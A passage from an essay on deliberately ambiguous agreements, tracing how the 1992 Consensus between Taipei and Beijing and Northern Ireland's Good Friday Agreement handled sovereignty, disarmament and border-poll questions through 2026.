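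The negotiators met again in Hong Kong from October 28 to 30. Ma Ying-jeou, then a senior official in Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council and later president, described the talks in a speech that Taiwan's Presidential Office published as *President Ma delivers address at symposium on "1992 Consensus"* (2012). Each side proposed five wordings, but they could not agree on any. SEF then proposed three more, including one under which each organization would state its own position on one China orally, so they would not need a common text.

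ARATS telephoned on November 3 to say that it fully respected and accepted SEF's suggestion. It wrote on November 16 that its own statement would say that both sides upheld the one-China principle and sought national unification, but that routine negotiations would not involve the political meaning of "one China". SEF had already announced that its position would follow the August resolution. The two organizations never signed a joint text on the question.

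ARATS had clearly accepted a procedure, but it is much less clear that it had accepted what SEF planned to say. Their public statements that November already differed, according to the translations in the Congressional Research Service's *China/Taiwan* (2013). SEF reported that each side would state its "respective principles" on one China, which allowed for two principles. ARATS said that each would make its own announcement to state "the one China principle", which allowed for only one.

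### A name invented in 2000

Su Chi, the head of the Mainland Affairs Council, coined the phrase "1992 Consensus" in April 2000. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which had long favored an independent Taiwanese republic, had just won the presidency for the first time. In Taiwan Today's *The 1992 Consensus* (2011), Su explains that Beijing stressed "one China" without mentioning different interpretations, while the DPP liked different interpretations but would not say "one China". He hoped a label containing neither phrase would let both sides keep talking. He expected Beijing to object to losing the words "one China". Instead, ARATS offered in August 2000 to resume talks on the basis of the new term, but the DPP government refused.

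Opponents have used the late invention of the name to argue that the KMT made up the agreement as well. Lee, who had chaired the council meeting in August 1992, told reporters a decade later, "There is no such thing" (Taipei Times, 2002). Ma insists the two sides put their consensus in writing. Neither is a neutral witness, because Lee had broken with the KMT by 2002 and Ma built his China policy on the term. Raymond Burghardt, the American representative in Taipei, said in 2001 that the two sides had exchanged faxes that amounted to an agreement to hold talks, and that he was not sure why anyone would call this a consensus.

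Burghardt's description fits the letters best. The legal scholars Chen and Cohen also find no meeting of minds about sovereignty and no intention to create a legal obligation. They regard the consensus as a fiction that the KMT and the Communist Party later found useful. But the two organizations that exchanged the letters did agree to proceed with practical business while each kept its own position, which is shelving in the sense used earlier. Calling this a "consensus" made it sound as if they had agreed on the question they had shelved.

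### Three accounts of the same exchange

The KMT summarizes the consensus as "one China, respective interpretations". In its view, the two sides agreed that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it, but each side may say which government represents China.

In his *Speech at the Meeting Marking the 40th Anniversary* of a 1979 message to Taiwan, Xi Jinping gave Beijing's version of the consensus, which is that the two sides "belong to one China and will work together toward national reunification". This version leaves out each side's right to interpret "one China" differently and adds reunification as a shared goal.

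The goal of unification predates Xi. ARATS mentioned it in its 1992 letter, and the guidelines that SEF cited as the basis for its own position also called for eventual unification. The KMT and Beijing each kept the part of the exchange that suited them, and by 2011 Ma was saying that both sides knew unification was "not open to discussion" (Taipei Times, 2011).

The DPP says there was no consensus to interpret. Tsai Ing-wen, its presidential candidate in 2011, argued that the term did not exist until Su invented it. The party's more basic objection is that both of the other accounts make Taiwan part of China. Chen and Cohen think that accepting the term would concede that Taiwan is part of China and rule out formal independence for the foreseeable future. The formula was therefore ambiguous about which government represented China, but it clearly treated Taiwan as part of China.

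Beijing has not always treated the KMT's version the same way. Between 1995 and 1998 it denied having agreed to different interpretations. A 2004 background article in China Daily still said that each side would explain the principle orally. In March 2008, President Hu Jintao told George W. Bush by telephone that talks with Taiwan should resume on the basis of the consensus. Xinhua's English report explained that the two sides accept one China "but agree to differ on its definition", while its Chinese report gave only the name. As in the 1979 communiqué, each audience had a text it could accept, since Ma could quote the English to skeptics in Taiwan and mainland readers saw no concession.

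### What the formula made possible

The chairmen, Koo Chen-fu of SEF and Wang Daohan of ARATS, met in Singapore in April 1993 and signed four agreements, the first between the two sides since 1949. Two covered the documents and registered mail that had started the argument. The agreements did not mention one China. SEF's delegates insisted on equal treatment, even in the seating.

Ma and Su say these talks could not have happened without the 1992 exchange. A writer in the Taipei Times (2008) replied that secret envoys had arranged the meeting in June 1992 and that it went ahead regardless of what happened in Hong Kong. Even if that is true, SEF and ARATS needed a way around Beijing's demand for a statement on one China before they could sign anything. The exchange probably removed an obstacle for two governments that already wanted to talk.

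The consensus did not prevent later quarrels. Beijing broke off the talks in 1995 over President Lee Teng-hui's visit to the United States, and hopes of reviving them ended in 1999 when he described the two sides as having a "special state-to-state relationship". President Chen Shui-bian of the DPP, who took office in 2000, offered to recognize a "1992 spirit" of dialogue, but the two sides began no formal negotiations during his eight years in office.

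On Ma's sixth day as president, in May 2008, SEF wrote to ARATS proposing to resume talks on the basis of the 1992 Consensus. ARATS agreed three days later, and a delegation from Taiwan was in Beijing by mid-June to discuss charter flights and tourism. The two organizations signed 23 agreements between 2008 and 2015. By late 2012 there were 558 direct flights a week. The number of mainland visitors rose from about 300,000 in 2008 to more than four million in 2015.

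The drafters avoided words that might imply an answer to the sovereignty question. They wrote "both sides of the Strait" instead of "China" and "Taiwan", and "personnel from the relevant responsible authorities" instead of "officials". An agreement on crime provided for the "repatriation" of suspects rather than their "extradition", which is the term states use with other states. In this way Beijing, which considers Taiwan a province, dealt with it on equal terms for seven years. In November 2015 Xi and Ma met in Singapore, the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since the civil war.

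By then the arrangement was in trouble in Taiwan. Beijing hoped that economic integration would lead to political integration, and many Taiwanese feared it would. Ma's government sent 19 of the 23 agreements to the legislature only for the record, avoiding a substantive review. In March 2014, when the KMT tried to push through a services trade agreement, students occupied the legislative chamber for 24 days and more than half a million people protested in the streets. The agreement never took effect.

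### Tsai's "incomplete test answer"

Tsai won the presidency for the DPP in January 2016. Before she took office, Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office warned that failing to recognize the consensus would change the status quo, according to the Hoover Institution. In her *Inaugural address* on May 20, she tried to satisfy Beijing without using the term. She said that SEF and ARATS had reached "various joint acknowledgements and understandings" in 1992, and "I respect this historical fact." She also promised to follow the Republic of China's constitution and a law that refers to the "Taiwan Area" and the "Mainland Area". A sympathetic reader in Beijing could have taken this to mean that both areas belong to one country, but the wording didn't require DPP voters to read it that way.

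The Taiwan Affairs Office called the speech an "incomplete test answer". In June, when asked about Cambodia's decision to send Taiwanese fraud suspects to the mainland over Taipei's protests, its spokesman said that communication was suspended because Taiwan had not recognized the consensus (Xinhua, *Mainland spokesman says cross-Strait communication mechanisms in suspension*, 2016). Xinhua's *Taiwan blamed for suspension of cross-Straits communication* (2016) reported that the suspension covered contacts between government departments and those between SEF and ARATS.

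Beijing did not renounce the 23 agreements. It kept flights and shipping going, since stopping them would have hurt both sides, but largely ended cooperation on crime. By 2017 the number of mainland visitors had fallen to about 2.7 million.

Chen and Cohen consider Beijing's response rigid and unnecessary, because Beijing had worked happily with Ma while disagreeing with his reading. Beijing could answer that Ma's reading at least ruled out independence, whereas Tsai's words did not. According to Domino Theory, Su later told foreign reporters that the phrase was "nothing" except a symbol of trust. If he was right, no paraphrase would have been enough, because Beijing wanted to hear a DPP president say the phrase itself.

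The formula was vulnerable to an election because it was one party's policy. KMT governments had conducted the 1992 exchange, named it and negotiated under it. Ma defended the formula in the 2012 campaign and won, so he could claim some democratic support for it, but that support did not bind the voters or the DPP four years later. Tsai had not broken a promise, because the DPP had never committed to the formula.

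### Xi explains what he means

In the speech of January 2, 2019 in which he defined the consensus, Xi also proposed exploring a "two systems" solution for Taiwan, referring to "one country, two systems", the arrangement under which Hong Kong was supposed to keep its own economic and legal systems under Chinese sovereignty. He presented the consensus and this arrangement as parts of a single program for unification, though he did not say that accepting the consensus meant accepting the arrangement. He invited Taiwan's political parties to send representatives to discuss the future on the basis of the consensus. He also said that the political differences should not be "passed down from one generation to the next", whereas Deng Xiaoping had been content to leave the Senkaku/Diaoyu question to a wiser generation.

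Tsai responded that afternoon. In *President Tsai issues statement on China's President Xi's "Message to Compatriots in Taiwan"* (2019), she said that her government had never accepted the consensus because Beijing defined it as "one China" and "one country, two systems". The DPP had made this argument for years. Chen Shui-bian (2007) called the consensus the "twin brother" of "one country, two systems" when Beijing was not yet challenging the KMT's interpretation. Tsai could now cite Xi's speech as evidence. The KMT rejected "one country, two systems" the next day, but it still had to defend a consensus that Xi had just defined without the clause letting each side interpret "one China" for itself.

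This revealed little new about China's aims, since Deng had proposed the same arrangement for Taiwan in 1984, but stating it alongside the consensus did harm. KMT politicians had been able to tell voters that the formula committed Taiwan to nothing beyond talks. That became much harder to believe, which ruined the formula for the people in Taiwan who used it, even though Beijing had not withdrawn from it.

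Tsai won reelection easily in January 2020. It is hard to say how much she owed to Xi's speech, because months of protests in Hong Kong had also damaged the appeal of "one country, two systems". After the defeat, KMT members debated whether to revise or abandon the consensus. Ma blamed Beijing for dropping "different interpretations" and keeping only "one China" (Yang and Chung 2020).

### The consensus in 2025 and 2026

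The KMT did not abandon the consensus. When the party elected Cheng Li-wun chairwoman in October 2025, Xi congratulated her and named the consensus and opposition to independence as the two parties' common foundation. In June 2026, Cheng described the status quo as both sides belonging to "one China" and called for talks on that basis, according to Focus Taiwan's *Returning to 'one China' status quo key to restarting talks* (2026). Her description matches the first half of Xi's definition. She presents dialogue with Beijing as a way to protect Taiwan, according to TIME's *Taiwan's Opposition Leader Says Talking to China Is the Island's Best Defense* (2026).

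The DPP still holds the presidency, now under Lai Ching-te, and its officials treat such language as Beijing's. That same month, the Mainland Affairs Council criticized a KMT vice chairman for echoing Beijing's narrative after he told a forum in China that shared heritage could improve relations (Focus Taiwan's *KMT official's 'shared heritage' pitch at China forum draws MAC rebuke*, 2026).

Beijing has not softened its condition. In October 2026, a spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office said that only recognition of the consensus, which "embodies" the one-China principle, could guarantee Taiwan's peace and security (*Nur durch Anerkennung von „Konsens von 1992“ können Stabilität und Sicherheit Taiwans gewährleistet werden*, 2026). He added that talks could resume only if separatist activity stopped.

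A mainland blog has been publishing essays on what "one country, two systems" might mean in practice. One contributor, the Taiwanese academic Ci-Ze Li, wants Taiwan to keep democratic elections, final judicial authority and a locally controlled defense force. Jia, Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Would Beijing Accept Taiwan on These Terms?*, doubt that such an open discussion appeared there by accident, though nobody has established who runs the blog. The essays discuss the terms of unification, which SEF and ARATS kept out of their agreement on registered mail.

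## The Good Friday Agreement

The Good Friday Agreement of April 10, 1998, also called the Belfast Agreement, largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. The parties left open whether the territory would stay in the United Kingdom for good or join the Republic of Ireland, but they agreed on how its people could decide, which Beijing and Taipei never did. Voters on both sides of the Irish border approved the agreement. It was much vaguer about paramilitary weapons, and largely for that reason Northern Ireland had no working government of its own for most of the next nine years.

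When Britain partitioned Ireland in 1921, six northern counties with a Protestant majority remained in the UK. Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want to keep Northern Ireland British. Nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. From the late 1960s, the Irish Republican Army (IRA), loyalist paramilitary groups on the unionist side and the British security forces fought a conflict known as the Troubles, in which about 3,500 people died.

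Multi-party talks opened in June 1996 under George Mitchell, a former US senator. David Trimble led the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP), then the largest unionist party, and the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) spoke for most nationalists. Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, joined in 1997 after the IRA renewed its ceasefire. Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) walked out, objecting that the British government had been unclear about disarmament. The parties never signed the text they agreed on, according to the PA-X Peace Agreements Database's *The Agreement Reached in the Multi-Party Negotiations*. The British and Irish governments signed a separate treaty that commits them to carry it out.

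### What the parties settled about sovereignty

Northern Ireland's present status is unambiguous. Under the draft British law annexed to *The Agreement*, it "remains part of the United Kingdom" and cannot leave without the consent of a majority of its people voting in a poll. If a majority votes for a united Ireland, both governments must introduce legislation to bring it about.

This consent principle was older than the agreement. *The Belfast/Good Friday Agreement*, a briefing for the British parliament (Torrance, Curtis and McCaffrey, 2023), traces it to 1921. A 1949 law required the consent of Northern Ireland's parliament, which always had a unionist majority, and a 1973 law gave the decision to voters. In a poll that year, 98.9 percent chose to stay in the UK, but most nationalists boycotted it. In 1998 Sinn Féin backed an agreement that contained the principle, and Ireland rewrote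 its constitution to match.

Articles 2 and 3 of Ireland's 1937 constitution claimed the whole island as national territory. The new Article 3 expresses the "firm will of the Irish nation" to unite the people who share the island, but only peacefully and with the consent of majorities in both jurisdictions. Ireland gave up its legal claim but kept the aspiration, conceding more than any claimant did in Antarctica. To avoid giving up the claim for nothing, Ireland made the amendment conditional. Voters approved it in May 1998, but it would take effect only once the Irish government declared that the agreement bound Ireland, and it would lapse if no declaration came within twelve months, unless parliament extended the deadline. Parliament had to do so, and the old claim ended on December 2, 1999, the day the new institutions received their powers.

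The agreement also separated nationality from territory. Everyone born in Northern Ireland to a parent who is British, Irish or entitled to live there indefinitely may identify as British, Irish or both and hold both citizenships, and this right would survive a change of sovereignty. Whichever state governs must act with "rigorous impartiality". These guarantees lower the stakes of a future vote, because the losing side would keep its passports and its claim to equal treatment. But the British government never wrote the right to choose into nationality law. Most people born in Northern Ireland are automatically British, so those who want to be only Irish have to renounce British citizenship.

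Unionists and nationalists could each find what they needed in the same few sentences of the Agreement. The right of self-determination belongs to "the people of the island of Ireland alone", a phrase nationalists had long wanted because it gives people in Great Britain no vote. But exercising that right requires the consent of a majority in Northern Ireland, as unionists had always insisted. Under the next clause, Northern Ireland's place in the UK "reflects and relies upon" the present wish of its majority, which unionists could take to mean that the Union was safe while most people there supported it, and nationalists could take to mean that it was provisional.

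Politicians presented the text accordingly. Bill Clinton told Trimble by telephone on the afternoon of Good Friday that Trimble could "rightly claim" to have secured the principle of consent, according to a transcript from the Clinton Presidential Library (1998). Mark Durkan of the SDLP later pointed out that the agreement never calls Northern Ireland an integral part of the UK, "precisely because the whole thing is conditional".

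Clinton and Durkan were both right. The two sides understood the rule in much the same way but disagreed about where it would lead, much as Washington and Beijing each expected time to help its own position on Taiwan. In *The Belfast ‘Good Friday’ Agreement and Unconstructive Ambiguity* (2020), the legal scholar Lisa Claire Whitten describes this as an agreement about means that left the dispute about ends unresolved. It is closer to shelving than to constructive ambiguity, as defined earlier, but it adds a procedure for reopening the question.

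That procedure resembles Powell's lottery in that a vote for unity would transfer the whole territory, possibly by a tiny margin, and the losers might refuse to accept the result. No such vote has yet been held under the agreement, so their response remains untested.

### An undefined trigger for a border poll

A British minister, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, decides when to hold the vote, usually called a border poll. The minister "may" order one at any time, and "shall" do so if "it appears likely to him" that a majority of those voting would choose a united Ireland. Polls must be at least seven years apart.

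Some of the provisions on Irish unity are precise. A majority of those voting means half the votes plus one, with no minimum turnout. When the British parliament debated the law in 1998, Trimble proposed requiring 60 percent for unity. Paisley proposed allowing a poll only after a cross-community vote in favor of holding one. Both amendments failed.

The word "likely" is less precise. Lonergan and Borges de Carvalho, writing on an international law blog, cite studies in which people took it to mean anything from just over 50 percent to 66 percent. The law doesn't list the evidence that the minister must consider, such as opinion polls, election results or a vote in the Assembly. In a case brought by the campaigner Raymond McCord, the High Court in Belfast held in 2018 that polls and elections may be part of the evidence, but that the minister decides how to weigh it.

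The Court of Appeal was firmer in 2020 about what follows from the minister's assessment. As Nyatanga (2026) explains in *‘Off the Table’?*, the court said that a minister who thinks unity would probably lose has discretion to decline to hold a poll because it would be divisive or distracting, but one who thinks unity would probably win has a duty to call it, even if a poll seems contrary to the public interest.

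In 1998 nobody needed a clearer definition of when Britain must call a poll on Irish unity, because everyone expected unity to lose. According to the lawyers Lonergan and Borges de Carvalho, the unionist majority in elections shrank from 35 percentage points in 1921 to 5 after the agreement, and to half a point by 2022. They worry that a British government could refuse a poll that the evidence required, or call one early, when it expects unity to lose, so as to rule out another for seven years. Unionists fear that a government sympathetic to unity might call a poll prematurely. The two lawyers argue that good faith obliges Britain to publish its criteria for calling one.

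Publishing the criteria would have drawbacks too. If the minister announced that, say, six consecutive polls above 50 percent for Irish unity would trigger a vote, both sides would campaign around every survey and quarrel over the pollsters' methods. But under the present arrangement, nationalists have to trust the private judgment of a minister from a government they want to leave.

It is also unclear whether the Republic would have to vote on the same day as Northern Ireland. Consent must be "freely and concurrently given, North and South", which suggests that it would. According to Torrance and colleagues, an academic working group on unification referendums concluded that the two votes need not coincide.

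### "Any influence they may have"

The passage on disarmament, which the parties called decommissioning, is short. Almost every phrase in its central sentence, in paragraph 3, left somebody room to maneuver.

All participants first "reaffirm their commitment to the total disarmament of all paramilitary organisations". The goal is clear, but the participants were governments and political parties, not the IRA, and Sinn Féin maintained that it and the IRA were separate organizations.

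The participants also promise to work "constructively and in good faith" with the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning. The British and Irish governments had set up the commission in 1997, under the Canadian general John de Chastelain, to monitor, verify and report on the disposal of weapons. It had no power to make anyone hand them over.

The parties undertake to "use any influence they may have" to achieve disarmament. This obliges them only to try, and the words "any" and "may" allow for a party having no influence. Sinn Féin could therefore accept the obligation without admitting that it controlled the IRA or promising that any weapons would be destroyed. The Antarctic Treaty uses "may have" in much the same way, to protect Soviet and American rights without conceding that they existed.

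The target was the decommissioning of all paramilitary arms "within two years" of the referendums, which meant by May 2000. The sentence gives no start date. Since it requires the parties to use their influence to achieve decommissioning by the deadline, a party could argue that it had kept its word even if the date passed and the weapons remained.

The Agreement called for paramilitary disarmament "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement". Republicans took this to mean that the IRA would give up its weapons as the police were reformed, troops withdrew and the new institutions began working. Trimble considered disarmament part of the settlement, so he held that Sinn Féin could not take its share of the government while the IRA kept its whole arsenal.

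The passage refers to paragraph 25 of another section, under which the Assembly should exclude or remove ministers who do not use "only democratic, non-violent means", but it does not make disarmament a condition of holding office. Removal needed a cross-community vote, which required either majorities of both unionist and nationalist members or 60 percent overall with at least 40 percent of each group. After the first election, the SDLP held 24 seats and Sinn Féin, the other nationalist party, held 18. Unionists therefore could not remove a Sinn Féin minister unless much of the SDLP voted with them.

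The negotiators were exact when they wanted to be. They agreed that paramilitary prisoners would normally be free within two years if their organizations maintained "a complete and unequivocal ceasefire", and they attached no condition about weapons. The two governments had released 428 prisoners by July 28, 2000, more than a year before the IRA first put any arms out of use.

Several of Trimble's colleagues balked at paragraph 25 on the final day. In mid-afternoon Tony Blair, the British prime minister, sent him a short three-paragraph letter (Blair (1998), *Letter from Tony Blair to David Trimble (10 April 1998)*). Blair wrote that his government would "support changes" to the rules on exclusion if they proved ineffective in the first six months of the Assembly. He also confirmed that "in our view" decommissioning "should begin straight away".

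Blair's letter to Trimble supplied the starting date for decommissioning that the agreement lacked, but only as the British government's opinion. It still did not say that Sinn Féin would have to wait for office until the IRA had begun to disarm. The other parties had not approved the letter and were not bound by it. Washington had similarly used the Six Assurances to reassure Taipei about a text it had negotiated with Beijing. The letter helped Trimble accept the agreement that day and gave him a promise to quote afterward, but Blair could not make the IRA comply.

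### From the referendums to power-sharing

On May 22, 1998, 71.1 percent of voters in Northern Ireland approved the agreement on a turnout of 81 percent. In the Republic, 94 percent did so on a turnout of 56 percent. Polling suggested that only a bare majority of unionists had voted yes, which left Trimble little room for concessions. The new Assembly elected him First Minister on July 1, with Seamus Mallon of the SDLP as his deputy. On August 15, the Real IRA, a splinter group that rejected the peace process, killed 29 people with a bomb in the town of Omagh.

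Trimble then refused to form a government, called the Executive, until the IRA began to disarm. In *IRA arms impasse*, an April 1999 letter to a London newspaper, Tansey (1999) said he had asked the Northern Ireland Office for a copy of the agreement to see whether Trimble or Sinn Féin's president, Gerry Adams, was telling the truth. He found no requirement that the IRA start disarming before the Executive met. He was right about the text, but the governments had just taken a different position. The Independent reported that they had told Sinn Féin at Hillsborough Castle that an act of republican disarmament would be necessary for it to enter government. They were in effect trying to add this condition a year after the agreement, and Sinn Féin did not accept it.

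Ministers finally took office on November 29, 1999, after George Mitchell returned to mediate, and received their powers on December 2. The IRA had still not disarmed. Britain suspended the institutions on February 12, 2000, and restored them on May 30, after the IRA promised to put its weapons beyond use and allow inspection of some arms dumps. The IRA missed the May deadline for complete disarmament. Trimble resigned in July 2001, and Britain imposed two one-day suspensions, on August 11 and September 22, each giving the parties another six weeks to replace him. The IRA destroyed its first weapons that October, and Trimble returned.

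The next suspension began in October 2002, after police investigating an alleged IRA spy ring raided Sinn Féin's Assembly offices, and lasted more than four years. Officials still seem to have been reluctant even to mention decommissioning. In 2003, according to McCambridge in *Trimble warned that review of Assembly must include decommissioning*, Trimble expressed "incredulity" that the two governments' letter proposing a conference on the Assembly's progress did not mention the issue.

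In 2004 the governments tried stating the terms openly. Their plan, which the Quill Project's *Proposals for a Comprehensive Agreement at Leeds Castle* (2024) catalogs, called for an end to paramilitary activity, the decommissioning of weapons, support for the police and inclusive power-sharing, with a timetable. It failed that December, partly because Paisley wanted photographs of the weapons being destroyed and the IRA refused.

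The IRA ended its armed campaign in July 2005. On September 26, de Chastelain announced that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use, and a Catholic priest and a Methodist minister confirmed that they had watched. The main loyalist groups followed in 2009 and 2010. Two obstacles remained after the IRA disarmed. Sinn Féin still did not recognize the police, and the DUP refused to govern with Sinn Féin.

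Under the St Andrews Agreement of October 2006, Sinn Féin would first endorse the police and courts, which it did in January 2007, and the DUP would then share power. The governments also changed the rules so that the largest parties nominate the two first ministers, which meant DUP members did not have to vote for a republican. After an election in March, Paisley and Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, took office together on May 8, 2007.

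Explicit conditions therefore worked where vague ones had failed, but precision was not the only reason. The IRA had faced American pressure after the September 2001 attacks and public anger over a large bank robbery and a murder in the winter of 2004–05. The DUP, by then the largest unionist party, had no rival of similar strength ready to accuse it of betrayal.

### How the parties worked with the ambiguity

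For years after the agreement, the main parties responded to its ambiguities with ambiguous strategies for implementing it, according to David Mitchell's *Cooking the Fudge* (2009). Mitchell uses these strategies to explain both why the instability lasted and why it ended.

Trimble's conduct in November 1999 probably illustrates constructive ambiguity. He led his party into government before the IRA had begun to disarm, but gave a party official a postdated letter of resignation. This let him present himself to London and Dublin as sharing power, and to his own party as only delaying his refusal to do so without disarmament. Sinn Féin could say that it was using its influence with the IRA while denying that it spoke for the group.

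Filardo-Llamas (2008), a linguist at the University of Valladolid, analyzed the linguistic categories in the Agreement's text and argued that its vagueness creates a "paradoxical reality", a peaceful Northern Ireland that readers can interpret in different ways. In her view, the success of the peace process depended largely on such nuances, both in the document and in what politicians said about it. For example, the noun "decommissioning" has no subject, so the parties could endorse it without naming who would have to give up weapons. It also sounds less like surrender than "handing over guns" would.

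### Did the wording reward violence?

Dingley (2005), in *Constructive Ambiguity and the Peace Process in Northern Ireland*, calls the agreement an exercise in surrendering to terrorism. He argues that if the parties could sign only because each interpreted the words differently, they had not agreed at all. He blames the ambiguity for avoiding the real issues and for increasing segregation and hostility between the two communities. Less persuasively, he traces the ambiguity to the influence of postmodernism on British policy.

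Dingley's logical point fits the weapons passage well, because Trimble and Adams had incompatible ideas of what it required, but it fits the sovereignty clauses poorly, because the parties accepted the same rule there. The charge of surrender also leaves out what republicans conceded. They had fought for decades to remove Northern Ireland from the UK regardless of what its majority wanted, then took seats in an assembly that depended on that majority's consent. Dingley also published in January 2005, eight months before the IRA finished disarming.

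He has a stronger case on relations between the communities. Mitchell, who is far more sympathetic to the agreement, also concluded that constructive ambiguity had helped political progress without helping the communities get along. The voting rules may have contributed, because Assembly members must register as nationalist, unionist or "other", and the "others" count for less on the most important votes.

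Arthur Aughey, a political scientist at the University of Ulster, wrote in 2002 about the role of lying in the settlement, and there is evidence of deceit. Two days before the referendum, Blair published handwritten pledges, including one that people who used or threatened violence would be excluded from government. Many unionists reasonably took this to mean that Sinn Féin would stay out until the IRA disarmed, which the Agreement did not require. Blair admitted in his memoirs that he had sometimes stretched the truth past breaking point during the peace process.

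Defenders of the ambiguity usually reply that no agreement was possible without it. Sinn Féin would have rejected a text that made disarmament a condition of office, and Trimble would have rejected one that plainly ruled out such a condition. This is probably true of April 1998. The agreement also eventually achieved most of what its negotiators wanted. *Northern Ireland Good Friday Agreement*, from the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix, which tracks how far governments carry out peace accords, scores its implementation at 95 out of 100 after ten years. Fewer than 200 people died in political violence in the quarter century after 1998, against about 3,500 in the three decades before.

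But the misunderstanding hurt the parties that had done the most to negotiate the agreement. The UUP and the SDLP won 52 of the Assembly's 108 seats in 1998 and only 34 in 2007, while the DUP and Sinn Féin rose from 38 to 64. Trimble had assured unionists that weapons would be given up quickly, and they turned against him when this proved wrong.

### Brexit and the location of the border

The agreement barely addresses the physical border. Its only significant provisions on the border concern security, and committed Britain to removing military installations and reducing troops as the threat allowed. Torrance and colleagues note that no clause expressly prohibits customs posts. The negotiators had little reason to write one, because customs checks had stopped at the end of 1992 under the European single market, and Britain and Ireland were both members of the European Union.

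EU membership therefore made the dispute over sovereignty easier to live with, because neither side had to give anything up for the other to be comfortable. Once the soldiers had gone, a nationalist could drive from Derry to Donegal and see hardly any sign of entering another state. A unionist could point out that the border had not moved and that taxes, courts and currency changed there.

In June 2016 the UK voted to leave the EU, although 56 percent of voters in Northern Ireland voted to stay. Once Britain decided to leave the single market and the customs union too, officials had to inspect goods somewhere. Checks at the land border would have offended nationalists, while checks at ports on the Irish Sea would divide Northern Ireland from Great Britain and offend unionists. The UK could have avoided both by continuing to follow EU trade rules, but supporters of a complete break would not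 accept that. No wording could satisfy everyone, because the inspections had to happen in one place or the other.

Boris Johnson's government chose to put the trade border in the Irish Sea, in a protocol to the 2019 withdrawal agreement. The drafters still tried to allow two readings. In law, Northern Ireland remained in the UK's customs territory, but in practice it applied EU customs and product rules to goods. Unionists were not persuaded, because lorries from Scotland and England now needed paperwork.

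In September 2020 Johnson proposed a law to override parts of the protocol, saying it would protect the Good Friday Agreement. The European Commission's vice-president, Maroš Šefčovič, replied that the bill undermined a protocol designed to protect the same agreement. Whitten attributes part of this quarrel to uncertainty over the agreement's legal status. The British government presented the agreement to Parliament twice, first as a political agreement with an unratified treaty annexed, and then as a ratified treaty with the political agreement annexed. The wording was the same, but a court might enforce a treaty but not a political agreement. She calls this ambiguity unconstructive because it didn't help anyone agree.

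After Brexit, many unionists argued that the sea border needed their approval, because they had understood the principle of consent to cover any serious change in Northern Ireland's position within the UK. In February 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that the consent clause concerns only whether Northern Ireland leaves the UK for a united Ireland, so the 1998 text guaranteed less than many unionists thought they had been promised.

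The DUP's First Minister resigned in February 2022 in protest at the protocol, and the party kept the Executive closed for two years. This exposed another omission in the agreement, which FactCheckNI found has no plan for the collapse of the power-sharing government. Claire Hanna of the SDLP had said that direct rule by London alone was incompatible with the agreement and that some form of shared sovereignty would have to replace the Executive. Emma Little-Pengelly of the DUP replied that joint sovereignty would clearly breach the agreement. FactCheckNI examined both claims and could find neither prohibition in the text.

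A revised deal with the EU in 2023, the Windsor Framework, reduced the checks, and after further assurances from London the DUP returned to power-sharing in February 2024. Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin became the first nationalist First Minister. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 48 to 36 to keep the trading arrangements, by a simple majority and over unionist opposition. Loyalist groups had withdrawn their support for the Good Friday Agreement in 2021 but promised to oppose the protocol peacefully, and they mostly did, apart from some rioting that spring. The agreement on how to decide sovereignty survived the loss of ambiguity about the trade border.

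### The border-poll debate in 2026

The institutions were working in 2026. The British and Irish governments discussed a joint plan for dealing with unsolved crimes from the Troubles at one of their regular conferences, held at Hillsborough on April 30 (Government of Ireland, *British-Irish Intergovernmental Conference (BIIGC) 30 April 2026*, 2026). O'Neill was still First Minister in August, with Little-Pengelly as deputy First Minister.

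Andy Burnham became British prime minister in the summer of 2026 and appointed Chris Bryant as Northern Ireland Secretary. When reporters asked Bryant in July whether he believed there would be a united Ireland, he said he was deliberately avoiding the question and was not starting a poll that year (The Irish Times' *New Northern Secretary ‘deliberately’ avoids answering united Ireland question* (2026)). Declining to answer suited his office, since the minister has to judge voters' wishes and benefits from not appearing to share them.

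Burnham was less careful on August 27, when he said during his first visit to Belfast as prime minister that a border poll was "off the table". According to Savage and Black, in *Irish border poll ‘off the table’, says Andy Burnham*, he argued that the rifts from referendums take a long time to heal, citing Brexit and Scottish independence. Unionists were pleased, but Sinn Féin's leader, Mary Lou McDonald, told him he could not bury his head in the sand. Bryant then explained that Burnham had meant only that no one would discuss or hold a poll during that visit.

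Nyatanga considers the narrower version defensible and the broader one legally wrong. Burnham's reasons are good grounds for not using the discretion to call a poll. They would be irrelevant if a majority for unity became likely, because there would then be a duty to call one, whatever the prime minister thought of referendums.

No one with much influence claims that this point has arrived. Opinion polls have not shown a majority for unity, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Burnham's border poll comments*. The Sinn Féin politician John Finucane told an interviewer the next day that his party was not saying the "fairly ambiguous criteria" had been met (Wilson 2026, *Sinn Féin not saying the 'ambiguous criteria' for a border poll*).

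The Irish government nevertheless wants the criteria discussed. The Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, said so on September 7 as he prepared to meet Burnham, though he also said that the principle of consent remained central (McNally (2026), in *Taoiseach says criteria for Northern Ireland border poll need to be discussed*). Three days later, The Irish Times' *‘Unsatisfactory’ that British minister responsible for calling Irish unity poll, says Martin* (2026) reported his complaint that the decision belongs to a British minister. He wants London and Dublin to act together on it.

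Britain could publish criteria for calling a border poll without amending the agreement. In 2022 Peter Kyle, then Labour's spokesman on Northern Ireland, promised to set them out in detail as Secretary of State if the circumstances for a poll were clearly emerging. When the BBC asked what those circumstances might be, he would not specify them and said the agreement had already laid them out (The Irish Times (2022)).

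## The Oslo Accords and the Minsk agreements

In Northern Ireland, delays over decommissioning brought down governments but did not restart the conflict. The Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians and the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine also postponed the hardest questions, but what the parties did in the meantime made those questions harder to answer. Oslo was followed by an uprising in which more than 4,000 people died, and Minsk by the largest war in Europe since 1945.

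### Withdrawal "from territories"

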